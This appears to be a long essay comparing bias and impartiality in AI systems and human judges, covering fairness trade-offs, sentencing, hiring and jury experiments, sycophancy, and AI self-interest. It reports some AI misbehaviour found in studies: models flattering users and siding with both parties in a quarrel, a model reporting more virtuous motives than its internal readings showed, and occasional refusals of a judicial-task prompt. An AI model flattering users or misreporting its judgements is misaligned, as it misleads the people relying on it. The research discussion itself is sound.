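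Johnson draws a stronger conclusion in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, arguing that the design of algorithms is bound up with values. Data never determine which assumptions to use, and in her view the reasons for choosing some over others will draw on social and political considerations. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks this inference is hasty. Someone who believes that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form can generalise from one sample of a salt to all of them, and the reason for that assumption is a belief about crystals rather than a social or political consideration. He adds that if no assumption has an ultimate justification, values can't supply one either.

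Sterkenburg nonetheless accepts that values enter once somebody builds a real system. His example is a 1989 program that learned to read handwritten digits from postcodes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York. Someone had to decide that this mail was representative enough, and the program made errors on styles of writing missing from its training data. Such choices of data seem the right place to look for bias in practice, because they can easily neglect a particular group even though learning in general doesn't require that.

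### The bias paradox

If everybody needs biases, it is harder to say what is wrong with the bad ones. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, describes how feminist philosophers ran into this problem. Feminist historians, economists and biologists had shown that male dominance distorted work in their fields. But many feminist philosophers argued that impartiality was a false ideal, because every inquirer sees the world from a particular position. If impartiality isn't worth aiming at, it is unclear what is wrong with men's partiality. Antony calls this the bias paradox, and *The bias paradox* presents it as an apparent choice between objectivism and relativism.

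Critics of AI can make the same mistake. A critic who argues that no algorithm can be neutral, and then condemns a particular algorithm for not being neutral, needs some further standard to explain what is wrong with that one.

Antony proposes judging a bias by how it works in its surroundings. People readily accept that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. This habit of ascribing a dangerous trait to a whole kind is useful on a country walk, but it produces prejudice when people apply it to a religious minority after a few of its members commit a crime. She thinks the fault lies in the circumstances in which people use the habit, particularly where injustice has shaped what they see.

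She keeps objectivity as an ideal but redefines it. An inquiry is objective, in her sense, to the extent that the inquirers don't prefer one result over another. Tobacco companies shouldn't pay for research into smoking, for example, because wanting a conclusion to be true gives no reason to think it is. Wishes aren't constrained by the facts, unlike an assumption such as "light comes from above", which is worth keeping because it helps us to see correctly.

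This is a more promising standard for a machine than freedom from all bias, since a program has no financial stake in its conclusions, as a tobacco shareholder might. But Antony also wants researchers to have diverse interests, so that those interests don't all favor the same conclusions. If hundreds of courts bought their advice from one company, that company's interests could affect all of them, even if the program itself had nothing to gain.

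### How a program picks up a prejudice that nobody wrote

In her work on algorithms, Johnson uses a simple learning method, k-nearest neighbours, to explain how a harmless procedure can yield a harmful result. The programmer places labelled examples on a chart according to their features. When a new case arrives, the program places it on the chart, finds the closest examples, say five, and gives the new case the label most of them have. This works well for telling skis from snowboards by length and width.

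The chart could instead show people's ages, with a label for whether each person is good with computers. If most of the older people in the data are labeled "bad", the program will label a new 70-year-old "bad" too, even though no line of its code contains a stereotype about old people. Better sampling won't always help, because even a fair sample can reflect real differences that past discrimination produced.

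Deleting the offending feature often fails too. Johnson calls this the proxy problem. If the program can't use age, it may use how much a person trusts Fox News, whose viewers had a median age of 65, according to a 2016 figure she cites. A lender's program without access to race can use postcodes. The program's task is to find whatever predicts the label, so when we remove one useful feature, it uses the next best one.

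People do this as well. A hiring committee in philosophy might hide the applicants' names and look only at publications. By Johnson's figures, women wrote about 14 to 16 per cent of published papers in the field, though they made up about 25 per cent of its staff. Counting publications therefore disadvantages women, but ignoring publications discards what looks like good evidence of ability. Johnson adds that the traditional measures of success may reflect the same inequalities. If they do, predicting them accurately means reproducing those inequalities. She concludes that there is no purely algorithmic solution.

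In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson compares several evaluators who all reject Mary, an applicant for graduate study in mathematics. Mr T believes that women are worse at logic. Ms O sincerely says she believes in equality, but Mary doesn't seem suitable to her, for reasons she can't explain. MatGPT, an imaginary program, has learned from the careers of earlier students, most of them men. Dr R deliberately considers only test scores, and Mary's are low. Johnson argues that even Dr R's method may be biased against women, if their scores are lower because they have less access to preparation.

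One can accept this and still distinguish Dr R from Mr T. Mr T ignores evidence about Mary because she is a woman, whereas Dr R follows the rule "ignore sex" perfectly but may break the rule "don't pass on earlier disadvantages". A program that read the same scores as Dr R would also follow the first rule perfectly and might break the second.

### Bias and noise

Judges can also go wrong without any pattern. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use that word for unwanted scatter among judgements that ought to be the same, as when two judges give different sentences for the same crime. Statisticians have a simple way of separating noise from bias:

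mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared distances between each judgement and the correct answer. Bias here is the distance between the *average* judgement and the correct answer, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. The equation holds because each error is the sum of two parts, the judgement's distance from the average and the average's distance from the correct answer. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, which disappears when we average over all the judgements because distances above and below the average cancel out.

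Suppose the correct sentence for some crime is 5 years. Human judges give 5.5 years on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and a machine gives 6 years on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 years.

| | Bias (years) | Noise (years) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 |
| Machine | 1 | 0.2 | 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 |

The machine has twice the bias but only about a quarter of the error. The less biased judge can therefore be the less accurate one, as it is here.

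A serious objection to choosing the machine on this basis is that its bias lengthens practically everyone's sentence. If 1,000 people commit this crime, the machine's sentences add up to 1,000 years too many, compared with 500 for the human judges. If the human sentences follow a bell curve, about 40 per cent of defendants get less than the correct sentence, while practically nobody does under the machine. People who think the state should above all avoid punishing too much might reasonably prefer the human judges.

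But the human judges also impose the most extreme sentences. On the same assumption, about 16 per cent of their defendants get 7.5 years or more, which the machine almost never gives. Squared error counts such cases heavily, since an error of 2 years counts four times as much as an error of 1. But the machine still does better without squaring, because the average size of its errors is about 1 year, compared with about 1.6 years for the human judges. The answer changes if we let one defendant's lenient sentence make up for another's harsh one, though it obviously doesn't make up for it from the point of view of the person serving the harsh sentence.

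A constant bias is also easier to correct. Subtracting a year from all the machine's sentences would cut its error to 0.04, whereas subtracting half a year from every human sentence would leave an error of 4. But we could make this correction only because we stipulated the right answer, which nobody can look up in a real court. Noise is easier to measure, since we can give the same file to 50 judges and see how far apart their sentences are without knowing which is right. Evidence that a machine is more consistent than people is therefore much easier to get than evidence that it is less biased, and it is tempting to mistake the first for the second.

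### When standards of fairness conflict

Even people who name their norms may be unable to satisfy all of them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been flagged as future criminals. The company behind COMPAS replied that its warnings were about equally reliable for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova soon showed why both statements could be true, as did Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan.

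Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, and 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B will reoffend. A tool flags 80 per cent of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders caught | 400 | 160 |
| All warnings | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong warnings | 100 | 40 |
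| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The tool works equally well for both groups by two sensible standards, yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a warning as a harmless person in group B. No cleverer programming can avoid this while keeping the other figures fixed, because they determine the rate of wrong flags:

wrong-flag rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

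Here p is the share of the group that will reoffend, v is the share of warnings that are right, and c is the share of reoffenders the tool catches. If v and c are the same for both groups but p differs, the wrong-flag rates must also differ, unless every warning is right or the tool catches nobody.

We could equalise the rates by wrongly flagging another 120 harmless people in group B. That would raise group B's rate to 20 per cent, but only half of the warnings in group B would then be right, and we would harm 120 people without helping anyone in group A. We could instead issue fewer warnings in group A, but we would then miss more of its reoffenders, some of whose victims would probably also belong to group A.

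Kleinberg and his colleagues proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability of reoffending. Their three conditions were that the probabilities are accurate within each group, that reoffenders get the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't reoffend do too. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly. Johnson notes that researchers take the result to apply to every predictor, human or not. A parole board would face the same conflict, even if nobody had ever calculated its rates.

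Johnson reads these disputes as disagreements about values. The arithmetic supports this reading, because it shows which standards conflict but not which should give way. It also assumes that the figures of 50 and 20 per cent are accurate. Records usually show who was arrested or convicted rather than who offended, so if the police watch group A more closely, its recorded rate may be too high. A tool tested against those records can meet all its targets and still be biased relative to who actually offended.

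### Political even-handedness

On political questions, people disagree about the norm as well as about who meets it. Kelly's account helps explain why. We tend to see bias in people who depart from the norms we accept, and we find that our own opinions agree with those norms, so we conclude that we aren't biased. Psychologists call this tendency the bias blind spot. A socialist and a libertarian may each sincerely report that a chatbot's answer about rent control leans toward the other side.

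Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that complete neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable. Developers' choices of data and training methods affect a system's answers, and so does how people use it. Even declining to answer can favour one side, for instance by leaving a popular falsehood uncorrected. Fisher and her colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose ways for developers to approximate it, such as presenting several reasonable views or being open about a system's leanings.

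The AI company Anthropic measured one such approximation in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Its researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and the two requests in each pair sought similar help for opposing political sides. One might ask for an argument for the Republican approach to health care and the other for an argument for the Democratic one. Anthropic's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. It gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 per cent for even-handedness and itself 94.

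This is a test of symmetry, or treating like cases alike. It can catch a model that writes three enthusiastic paragraphs for one party and one reluctant paragraph for the other, but it can't show whether the paired requests are alike. If the evidence strongly favours one side of a factual dispute, equally confident essays for each side will be even-handed, but one of them will be misleading. Kelly denies that like cases must always be treated alike, and people also disagree about which cases are alike. Someone has to decide which disputes have two respectable sides, and a high score doesn't show that they decided well.

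The scores also compare models only with one another, so they don't show whether a model is more even-handed than a newspaper editor or a civics teacher, who could answer the same paired requests.

### Which comparisons with people survive

A machine that learns can't be free of bias, but it can be less biased than specific people, in specific cases and by a specific norm. For example, we could send MatGPT and a hundred admissions tutors Mary's application twice, once under her name and once under the name Mark. If the tutors accepted Mark noticeably more often and MatGPT treated the two files alike, MatGPT would be less biased than those tutors in its response to the name. It might still mark down applicants from a women's college, so we would have to test for that separately.

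The conflict between standards of fairness doesn't rule out such claims either. When the groups differ, a fallible tool can't meet every standard perfectly, but one imperfect judge can still do better than another on all of them. Suppose that the figures in the table above describe a panel of human judges, and that a new program catches 90 per cent of the reoffenders in each group and is right in 90 per cent of its warnings. It would wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless people in group A and 2.5 per cent of those in group B, compared with 20 and 5 per cent for the judges. The gap between the groups would halve, from 15 percentage points to 7.5.

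A critic could still point out that the program, like the judges, is four times as likely to flag a harmless person in group A as one in group B. By that measure it is as biased as the judges were, although it wrongly flags half as many people.

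## How machine and human judgement compare on the same cases

The program that halved the gap between the two groups was hypothetical. To learn whether real systems do better than people, researchers have to give both the same cases.

In the fairest version of this test, researchers also change one detail that shouldn't matter and measure how much the verdicts change. Suppose 60 per cent of human judges uphold a conviction when the defendant is rude and 45 per cent when he is polite, while a model upholds it in 52 per cent of its answers for the rude defendant and 50 per cent for the polite one. The difference is 15 percentage points for the judges and 2 for the model. We can compare these differences without knowing whether the conviction was sound, as long as we agree that politeness shouldn't count.

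Experimenters can't test people and models in quite the same way. A judge who saw both versions of a case would guess what the experimenter was after, so each judge reads only one and the experimenter compares groups. A model carries nothing over between separate conversations, so it can answer both versions thousands of times. We can learn a lot from those answers about one model with one prompt, as we could about a single judge who answered thousands of times, but they can't stand in for answers from thousands of different judges. The published experiment may also be in the model's training data, whereas few judges will have read it.

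Many studies of machine bias don't include human judges. Such a study can establish that an applicant's race changes a model's rating, but not whether race would have changed a personnel manager's rating more.

### Predicting who will come back to court

The best-known comparison from before chatbots is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. They used the records of about 758,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, so the researchers trained a program to predict that risk from facts such as the charge and the criminal record. They called a failure to return "crime" for short.

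It was hard to compare the program with the judges because the records show outcomes only for defendants whom the judges released. If a judge jailed a defendant whom the program would have released, nobody knows whether that defendant would have returned to court. The judge may have had a good reason that the file doesn't record, such as how the defendant behaved in the courtroom.

The researchers worked around this problem by comparing judges who received similar mixes of cases but differed in strictness. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. We know which of the lenient judge's 90 failed to return to court. The program picks 10 of those 90 to jail, and we count how many of the remaining 80 failed to return. If the number is lower than among the strict judge's 80, the program chose its extra 10 better than the strict judge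 did.

The researchers found in simulations that the program could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. They found it could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

*Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI and judicial decisions, highlights another result from the same researchers. They trained a second program to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and it also did better than the judges, even though it had learned only from them. It probably did better because it applied their usual policy every time, without the variation that Kahneman and his co-authors call noise. *Man and machine* adds that judges did especially badly with high-risk defendants, and suggests that they give too much weight to the most striking features of a case.

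*Man and machine* also describes a tool that did worse than judges working alone. The PSA is a risk score that some American courts use in bail decisions. It made more mistakes than the judges and more often wrongly predicted that defendants would reoffend, so following its recommendations would have meant imposing cash bail more harshly than necessary.

These findings concern accuracy. Kleinberg and his colleagues did not change a defendant's name or manner to see whether the decision changed, so we can't tell from their figures how far irrelevant details swayed the judges or the algorithm.

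### Sympathy, precedent and the wrong state's law

The war crimes appeal did include such a swap. Posner and Saran took its design from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), in which Spamann and Klöhn report giving it to US federal judges. The judges spent 55 minutes on a slightly modified version of a real appeal from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Law professors predicted in a survey that precedent would affect the decisions more than the defendant's characteristics would. Instead, precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants.

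The 45 per cent difference is large, but the experiment was small. Spamann and Klöhn report 32 judges (Posner and Saran count 31), so only about 16 saw each defendant. If the 45 per cent is a difference in percentage points, it amounts to about seven judges, and the usual margin of error would be roughly 35 points either way. Sympathy probably influenced these judges, but the effect could have been modest or enormous.

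In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but didn't mention the defendant's characteristics. Anyone reading the opinions would have thought the judges were as indifferent to those characteristics as GPT-4o was. Posner's objection that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones therefore applies to human judges too. In both cases, it took an experiment to find out whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

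In their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and his co-author used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5, and a more technical problem. The question was which state's law should govern a claim for damages after a car accident. The materials came from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which Klerman and Spamann report giving them to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes to decide.

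Klerman and Spamann varied whether the judge sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident happened in Kansas and the parties lived in Nebraska or the other way round, and whether the materials made the injured person or the defendant more sympathetic. Under Wyoming's rule, the court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Under South Dakota's looser standard, the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which in this case pointed to the state where both parties lived. The correct answer therefore depended on where the judge sat and where the accident happened, but not on which party was more sympathetic.

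GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state 100 per cent of the time. The judges did so 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from choosing between Kansas and Nebraska at random.

But the judges probably favoured one rule rather than guessing. In a summary posted by Lutzi (2023), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman*, the experimenters say that judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident. A judge who always did this would be right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, and so would average 50 per cent despite being perfectly consistent.

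| Who decided | Did the law move the verdict? | Did sympathy move it? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges, war crimes appeal | No detectable effect | Yes |
| GPT-4o, war crimes appeal | Yes, strongly | No |
| Federal judges, car accident | Weak evidence at best | No evidence of it |
| GPT-5, car accident | Yes, every time | No |

The right-hand column shows evidence that machines are less biased than judges only in the war crimes appeal, though people often cite the two experiments together as evidence for this. The car accident experiment had about twice as many judges and found no evidence that sympathy influenced them. A war criminal may arouse stronger feelings than a motorist does, or the earlier result may have been partly luck. GPT-5 applied the law much better than the judges in the car accident case, but there is no sign that it was more impartial between the parties.

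### Whether a departure from the rule is a mistake

Posner and his co-author interpret the 52 per cent cautiously. They follow Klerman and Spamann in calling any departure from the law an "error", but warn that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. They end by noting that the models are moving toward error-free formalism, and ask whether this is making them better or worse than human judges.

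Their 2025 paper had been more favourable to the judges. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge in Kansas City, quotes its argument that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because they can depart from a rule when following it would be bad "from a moral, social, or policy standpoint". She was amused that the paper treated GPT-4o's resemblance to law students as a mark against the model, as Posner did again in his lecture. The Washington Post, in a passage that the University of Chicago Law School reprinted, asked whether the judges' fallibility and their wisdom might be the same thing.

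The car accident case lets us test this defence a little. If the departures were wise uses of discretion, we would expect most of them in South Dakota, where the standard leaves room for judgement, and hardly any in Wyoming, where the rule leaves almost none. The judges followed the law more often under the rule, but the difference could be due to chance. According to the University of Chicago Law School, they also occasionally made factual or legal errors, so at least some of the departures were ordinary mistakes.

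The war crimes appeal raises another problem for the defence. A judge who believed that a likeable defendant deserved a more generous reading of the law could have argued for it in her opinion, where others could have answered her. The judges didn't mention this in their written reasons, perhaps because they thought they weren't allowed to. But when a judge exercises discretion without acknowledging it, a higher court cannot review it.

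Defenders of human judges have a stronger argument about cases with no single right answer, because neither experiment tested GPT on one. In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, Schwartz (2026) describes a risk of "discretion flattening" that exists even if the AI isn't wrong. Courts constantly decide what is reasonable or proportionate, and the law often permits several answers. If many judges consulted the same model, they might all settle on the same answer.

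Some evidence points to flattening in the models themselves. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models and 500 people. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and half the ideal one. One question was how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. The models' answers generally tracked people's but varied less, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

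Not every model is formalistic on every task, though. Suppose a sign bans vehicles from a park and an ambulance drives in to collect someone who has collapsed. The driver breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which at least some language models responded to a rule's text and purpose much as people do, including in new cases and under different system prompts.

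AI models that are each consistent may still disagree completely with one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking it 100 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. These figures include no human baseline. If two courts used different models, a litigant's chances could depend on which court heard her case, as they now depend on which judge does.

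### Traits of the parties

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether models respond to irrelevant facts about the parties. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, or the judge's age. They left out cases in which the fact was legally relevant, so they wouldn't vary a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. This gave them 177,100 versions covering 65 kinds of fact, and they asked 16 models to pass sentence.

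The researchers tested 15 of the models with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Changing a fact still changed the sentence in more than 15 per cent of the documents on average. Some of these changes could be random, because a model can answer the same question differently even at that setting, so the researchers checked whether the changes went in a consistent direction.

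The researchers tested 96 values for each model, so at a significance threshold of 10 per cent we would expect about 10 to look influential by chance even if the model was unbiased. They therefore calculated how likely it was that chance alone would produce as many positive results as they found. By this test, 14 of the 15 models were biased. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of the 13 models with results for it, but the victim's age did in only one. Where the defendant's sex made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences. People with rural household registration tended to get longer ones.

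These figures count the effects the researchers could detect, and with around a thousand documents for each fact, they could detect fairly small ones. A model with 20 slight biases would look worse on this measure than a model with one severe bias.

The study also lacks a full human comparison, because Hu and her colleagues had judges' real sentences for the original cases but none for the versions with altered defendants. They cite earlier research that found the same biases among human judges, including leniency toward women and harsher treatment of people from the countryside. The models probably learned some of these biases from people, but this evidence doesn't show whether the models or the judges are more biased.

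Figures from court records can't easily fill the gap. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) cites a US Sentencing Commission finding that Black men received federal sentences 13.4 per cent longer on average than comparable white men. Researchers can't change the race on a real defendant's file and have him sentenced again, so the figure depends on how well the statisticians matched the men. It also comes from a different country and different crimes.

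The models that predicted the real sentences more accurately were also more biased, as we would expect if the real sentences contain bias, and newer or larger models were no fairer. But Hu and colleagues mostly tested small and medium-sized models that don't reason at length before they answer. On average, these models missed the real sentence by more than five years, so they would have been unfit for use in court even if they had been perfectly fair. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

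Human and machine figures are easier to compare in hiring. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names that suggested the applicant's race and sex. The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men than to otherwise similar applicants. The researchers estimate that these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

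No human recruiters scored those CVs. The nearest comparison is an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to more than 100 large US employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than applicants with distinctively white names. The models' racial gap is about the same size, but it measures who cleared a cut-off that the researchers chose rather than who got a reply, so we can't conclude that the models are as biased as the employers. The employers showed little difference on average between men and women, whereas the models favoured women. If that difference is real, replacing the employers with the models would introduce a new bias.

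### Jurors that models play

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested whether an emotional statement from the defendant changes AI models' verdicts. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 controversial criminal cases and a set of jurors, such as a 28-year-old woman who works at a Chicago law firm and has attended Black Lives Matter protests. Twenty models then played those jurors, and each decided the cases with and without the statement, for a total of 432,000 decisions. A human expert had graded the possible verdicts by severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

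The statement left the verdict unchanged about 68 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model. It made verdicts harsher on average in 15 of the 20 models. The average effect ranged from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt.

Jurors were generally more lenient toward defendants whose background suited their politics, and this match mattered more reliably than emotion or remorse did. Conservative jurors were also harsher than liberal ones.

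Wu relates these patterns to earlier research on real jurors, including an experiment in which 66 to 75 per cent of them kept their first impression of a case. The resemblance is not good evidence that the models themselves are partial, because Wu had told them to play particular people with particular politics. A model that plays a conservative and convicts more readily may just be playing the part well. The experiment does show that a few lines in a system prompt can produce partial verdicts, which matters to anyone who has to trust a court's software without seeing its prompt. To find out whether the models are partial by default, we would have to run the same cases with no juror profile.

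### Where models lean and people don't

Some biases are stronger in models than in people, and these are the hardest to reconcile with the hope that machines would have human flaws to a lesser degree. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would have better results. They gave 22 dilemmas to several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models endorsed inaction more than the people did. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, found the same thing, the second using everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

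Whether this makes the models worse judges is debatable. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and they might say that the models were right and the Americans too quick to act. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", which is much harder to defend because their advice could flip with the wording. A model with this bias might say no when a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague, and no again when she asks whether she should keep quiet. The people in the study didn't share this tendency. The researchers compared models with and without the later training that turns them into assistants, and traced both biases to that training. If they are right, developers introduced these biases and could presumably reduce them.

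Language models also tend to rate some people's motives more favourably than humans do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who finds that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment he never gave. The doctor either reports the colleague or keeps quiet. In an earlier study, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the doctor's motives on a scale from 1 to 6. When the doctor reported the fraud, Google's Gemma 4 12B rated his concern for others about 0.9 to 1.2 points higher than people did, and his wish to harm the colleague about 0.5 to 1 point lower. Nine other models, including four recent Claude models, showed broadly the same pattern.

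The difference was clearer when people and the model described motives in their own words. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of answers from the 201 human participants mentioned a wish to hurt or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1 per cent of Gemma's. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to 55 to 93 per cent, so the model could recognise malice when the story included a reason for it.

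Wu and Shi then examined Gemma's internal activity to find out why it rated people's motives so generously. They trained simple detectors to measure how strongly the model registered each motive internally, and compared these readings with its ratings. The two agreed for bad motives, which suggests that the model wasn't detecting more of them than it reported. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the readings, so the model seems to have reported more of these good motives than it detected.

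The doctor is fictional and has no true motive, so we can't say whether the models or the people were more accurate. People may be too cynical about whistleblowers. But if a hospital used such a model to sort complaints, and some came from staff with a grudge, it would give accusers the benefit of the doubt at the expense of the people they accused. The model also wasn't generous to everyone. It rated the doctor who kept quiet lower than people did on every motive, including the good ones.

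*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) compares several models with human benchmarks and reports a similar favouritism toward victims. People tend to see someone as more moral because she has been a victim, and the models did this more than people do. But the models showed less of the halo effect, in which one good quality makes us think well of someone in unrelated ways. The answers varied a good deal between models and between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer.

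In the study of reasonableness, Patel and colleagues found that models gave answers more favourable to governments and corporations than people did. One question asked how many days the government may hold an immigrant before deporting him, where a higher number favours the government. The models' answers were also closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. The researchers call these findings initial and ask for more systematic work. If the pattern holds up, the models would be poor judges of disputes between a citizen and the state, even if a person's race or charm never affected their verdicts.

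### Partiality to whoever is asking

In all these experiments, the person typing had no stake in the answer, but most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel are involved in it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and in a quarrel this means taking the user's side.

We can test directly whether a model is impartial in Gert's sense. Suppose Carla and Dev disagree about who should pay for a fence. We describe the dispute to the model as Carla would, then in a separate conversation as Dev would, with the same facts both times. If the model is impartial between them, it will give the same answer about who should pay in both conversations.

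In *ELEPHANT*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on moral conflicts told from each side. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told each party that they weren't in the wrong. The researchers also found that, when asked for personal advice, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human advisers did.

In a related paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and other colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, or about 60 times for every 40. They did so even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

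Some of the human advisers in these comparisons were strangers on the internet, including readers of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Those readers come to judge people they will never meet. A user's best friend might well flatter her as much as a chatbot does. The results therefore show that models favour the asker more than strangers do, but not how models compare with friends. To get a human figure comparable to the 48 per cent, we would need to send Carla and Dev separately to the same human advisers and count how often the advisers sided with both of them.

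Sycophancy is an unusual form of partiality because the model favours whoever it is talking to. It would side with Dev as readily as with Carla if he asked. Assuring both of them that they are right makes it harder for them to agree on who pays for the fence between them, even though the model could be said to treat them equally by giving each the same flattery.

In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, Cheng and her colleagues found that talking to a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers as better. This helps explain why models are sycophantic, since developers train them partly on which answers people prefer.

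This limits what we can infer from the war crimes appeal. The defendant's charm didn't affect GPT-4o's decision, but the defendant wasn't the user. If his lawyer had typed in the same facts and asked whether the conviction was unjust, the answer might have been different. Testing a model on a neutral case file can't show whether it favours its user. Someone who wants an impartial opinion about her own quarrel can describe it in the third person without saying which party she is, though the facts she chooses to include may still reveal it.

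## Whether a system without a self can be selfish

A chatbot has nothing to gain by taking Carla's side in the quarrel about the fence, but a human adviser might. Her brother may want to stay on good terms with her, and the neighbour on her other side may hope she will pay for his fence next. Many people expect machines to be fairer than humans because machines have no savings, careers or reputations to protect, so nothing seems to tempt them to cheat.

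Whether this is right depends partly on what we mean by selfishness, because the word covers several traits that don't always go together.

### Self-interest, self-preservation, self-preference and ego

Self-interest is concern for one's own good. There is nothing wrong with it when a tenant looks for a lower rent, but it becomes a problem when it affects a decision that shouldn't depend on it, as when a judge owns shares in a company being sued in her court.

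Self-preservation is a tendency to keep oneself in existence. It usually serves self-interest, but a dying man in great pain may think a longer life would be worse for him. A computer virus copies itself and so survives attempts to delete it, although nothing is good or bad for the virus.

Self-preference is a measured tendency to rate oneself, one's own output or one's associates above equally good alternatives. A cook who always prefers her own soup to others that are just as good has this tendency, even if there is no prize to win.

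Ego is the self-concern that distorts how a person sees others and the world. The philosopher Iris Murdoch gave an example in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A mother thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, brusque and childish, though she behaves perfectly toward her. Murdoch supposes that the daughter-in-law has since emigrated or died, so any later change must be in the mother's mind. The mother then admits to herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and youthful rather than undignified and childish.

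Murdoch accepts that the mother-in-law could be deceiving herself so that she can think well of her son's marriage, but says her example is of a woman who really comes to see more justly.

The mother-in-law gained nothing by thinking her daughter-in-law vulgar, so ego can distort judgement where self-interest isn't involved. The distortion also didn't show in her conduct, and a researcher who had recorded everything she said to her daughter-in-law would have found no fault with it before or after the change. This makes ego very hard to test for in a machine. The experiments mostly measure self-preference and self-preservation instead.

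### The argument from having nothing at stake

The argument that AI systems are unselfish is that self-interest can distort judgement only in a being with interests of its own, and that AI systems have none, so self-interest doesn't distort their judgement.

The argument is valid, and its opening premise looks true by definition, but its conclusion is weaker than it seems. A buyer who uses an AI system to compare software suppliers wants to know that it won't favour its own maker. The example of the cook shows that a judge can favour herself without pursuing any benefit. To reassure the buyer, the argument would need the stronger premise that only a being with interests of its own favours itself at all.

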